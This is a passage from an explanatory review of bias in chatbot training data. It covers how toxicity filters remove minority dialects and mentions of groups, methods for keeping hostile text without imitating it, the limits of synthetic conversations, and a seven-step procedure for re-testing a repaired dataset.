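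Stronger treatment widened the gap between the dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high for African American English as for White-aligned English, but almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting of another steering method. Xu and colleagues blame the labels, which contain the dialect error described earlier. Many toxic comments also mention the minorities they attack, so a model learns to avoid the dialect and mentions of minorities as well as the abuse.

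Newer filters still have this fault. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web text and counted the mentions of named people each removed. The word list used to filter C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The two other kinds of toxicity filter, a list of slurs and three classifiers, also removed mentions of women most. Part of the difference comes from pornography, since porn actors were the largest group among the Western women whose mentions were removed. Developers may well want to remove that text.

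Filtering for "quality" does not solve the problem. One filter that kept text resembling popular web pages retained 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the toxic ones, so deleting the same number of sentences at random would have removed more toxic ones.

A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared four filters on sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged. The word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, whose gender matches their sex at birth. Because the comparison excluded sentences that no filter flagged, these rates don't show how much text about either group the word list would remove overall.

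The researchers also asked two students which of 500 sentences they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. That figure would probably be lower in a random sample, since the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic tools disagreed. All four filters also let through 2,948 sentences that a moderation model classed as toxic or unfair to a group.

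### Keeping hostile text without imitating it

Some researchers have started to question whether developers should delete hostile text at all. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of a model's training data works well and is hard to undo, but suggests that the same won't be true for tendencies such as toxicity. A model can be rude without the kind of precise facts it needs to explain a pathogen.

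The 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues supports keeping some toxic text in the training data, whether or not DPO follows. A prompt asking for respectful replies lowered the toxicity score to 32.1 for the model trained without 4chan posts and to 29.1 for the one trained with 10%, although the second was more toxic to begin with. The researchers also tried steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. Weak steering lowered the scores to 36.3 without the 4chan posts and 16.3 with them.

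The benefit depends on how the model is later corrected. It was small after ordinary fine-tuning (toxicity scores of 39.3 without the posts and 37.6 with them), and under steering it shrank once the 4chan share rose above 10%. The researchers tested one-billion-parameter models and measured toxicity in general, so nobody knows whether politely worded stereotypes behave the same way. The result also doesn't justify fine-tuning a finished assistant on a hostile dataset, because no later stage of training will correct the assistant.

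Dialogue data allow a more selective approach, in which the model reads hostile utterances but doesn't learn to write them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, changed the training formula to

$$-\sum_{i:\,l_i=0} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $l_i$ is 1 if a classifier has labelled the word $x_i$ as toxic and 0 otherwise. Toxic words stay in the context, so the model uses them to predict what comes next, but it gets no reward for predicting the toxic words themselves.

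The test used a one-billion-parameter model, with toxic Reddit threads making up about 5% of the text in the last stage of training. The model recognised toxic comments better, and wrote fewer of them, than one trained on the same threads in the ordinary way. Training only on the harmless sentences from those threads didn't improve recognition, so the improvement depended on including the hostile ones.

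Applied to a dialogue dataset, the method would let a chatbot learn from someone's good answer to an insult without learning the insult. But the classifier judged each sentence alone, and "I agree" is harmless on its own, so the chatbot would still learn to say it after a hateful remark (the yea-sayer effect). To prevent this, a developer would need labels that take account of the preceding turns. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes another alternative to deletion, which is to rewrite harmful text so that it explains the harm. This keeps the information but replaces a person's words with a model's.

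### Synthetic conversations as a replacement

A developer can go further and have a model write the whole dataset. This is cheap, protects people's privacy, and gives the developer control over who appears in it. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) describes medical conversations with invented patients who vary in age, sexual orientation and gender identity. It also warns that such data can contain the biases of the model that wrote it and shouldn't replace tests on real consultations.

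Good evidence supports the first warning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) mixed real biographies with model-written ones, most of which came from prompts designed to introduce bias. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the model got better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. In hiring recommendations, text from neutral prompts, which left gender out, produced the widest disparities. Repeating the cycle made the bias worse. The researchers tried warning labels, masked group words and an extra training penalty, but each helped only with some tasks and biases.

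Role-play needs particular care. Ostrow and Lopez (2025) found in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* that models write stereotyped portrayals of these groups, so a synthetic version of LIGHT could replace the crowdworkers' stereotypes with a model's.

Synthetic speakers also don't talk like real ones. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) reports substantial differences in how often the two contradict themselves or fail to cooperate. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers were more polite than real ones and more inclined to ask questions. An assistant's success rate with simulated customers also differed from its rate with real ones, by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African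 American English. A developer who replaces a biased dataset with conversations like these may lose the speech of people the old one treated badly.

Some of this can be fixed. Liu, Khaziev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Personas*, point out that every synthetic conversation can be plausible while the dataset has the wrong mix of users, such as too few who make short, businesslike requests. They generated conversations in proportion to the types of behaviour in a real dataset. This reduced the average mismatch across 12 behaviours to 0.177, from 0.234 for the best earlier method, where 0 is a perfect match. None of the 12 behaviours concerns how speakers treat groups, and copying a hostile dataset's mix too closely could reproduce its hostility. Synthetic text is therefore better suited to filling a specific gap, like the one the 507 LIGHT conversations filled, than to making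 up a whole dataset.

### Testing the repaired dataset

The measure that guided a repair can't show whether the repair worked. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 utterances contains 1,000 biased ones. A classifier finds 600 of them and wrongly flags 1,980 others, and the developer deletes everything it flagged. The same classifier will now give the dataset a bias score of zero, but 400 of the remaining 97,420 utterances, or 0.41%, are still biased. People who read a random sample of 2,000 remaining utterances would find about eight biased ones.

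A second classifier helps only if it misses different sentences from the first. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that one classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another flagged, so testing with it could reveal what the other missed. But it flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective, a third classifier, flagged, so agreement between those two would be weaker evidence that a repair had worked.

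A sound re-test has seven steps:

1. Before the repair, reserve one measuring tool that will play no part in it. Choose one built from different labels or word lists.
2. Repair the dataset with the other tools, and keep a copy of everything deleted or changed.
3. Score the original and the repaired dataset with the reserved tool. Have people label a random sample of each without knowing which version they are reading.
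4. Calculate the share of text by and about each group that the repair removed. Ask members of the most affected groups to read some of it.
5. Train models on the original and the repaired dataset, with the random-deletion comparison and repeated seeds described earlier, and score the replies with the reserved tool.
6. Run counterfactual pairs for every group, including those the repair didn't target, and look for bias in both directions.
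7. Check that the chatbot is still useful, with separate results for people who write in a minority dialect.

If the repair tool's score falls but the reserved tool and the human readers find as much bias as before, the developer has removed only what the repair tool could detect, and the dataset should keep its old rating.
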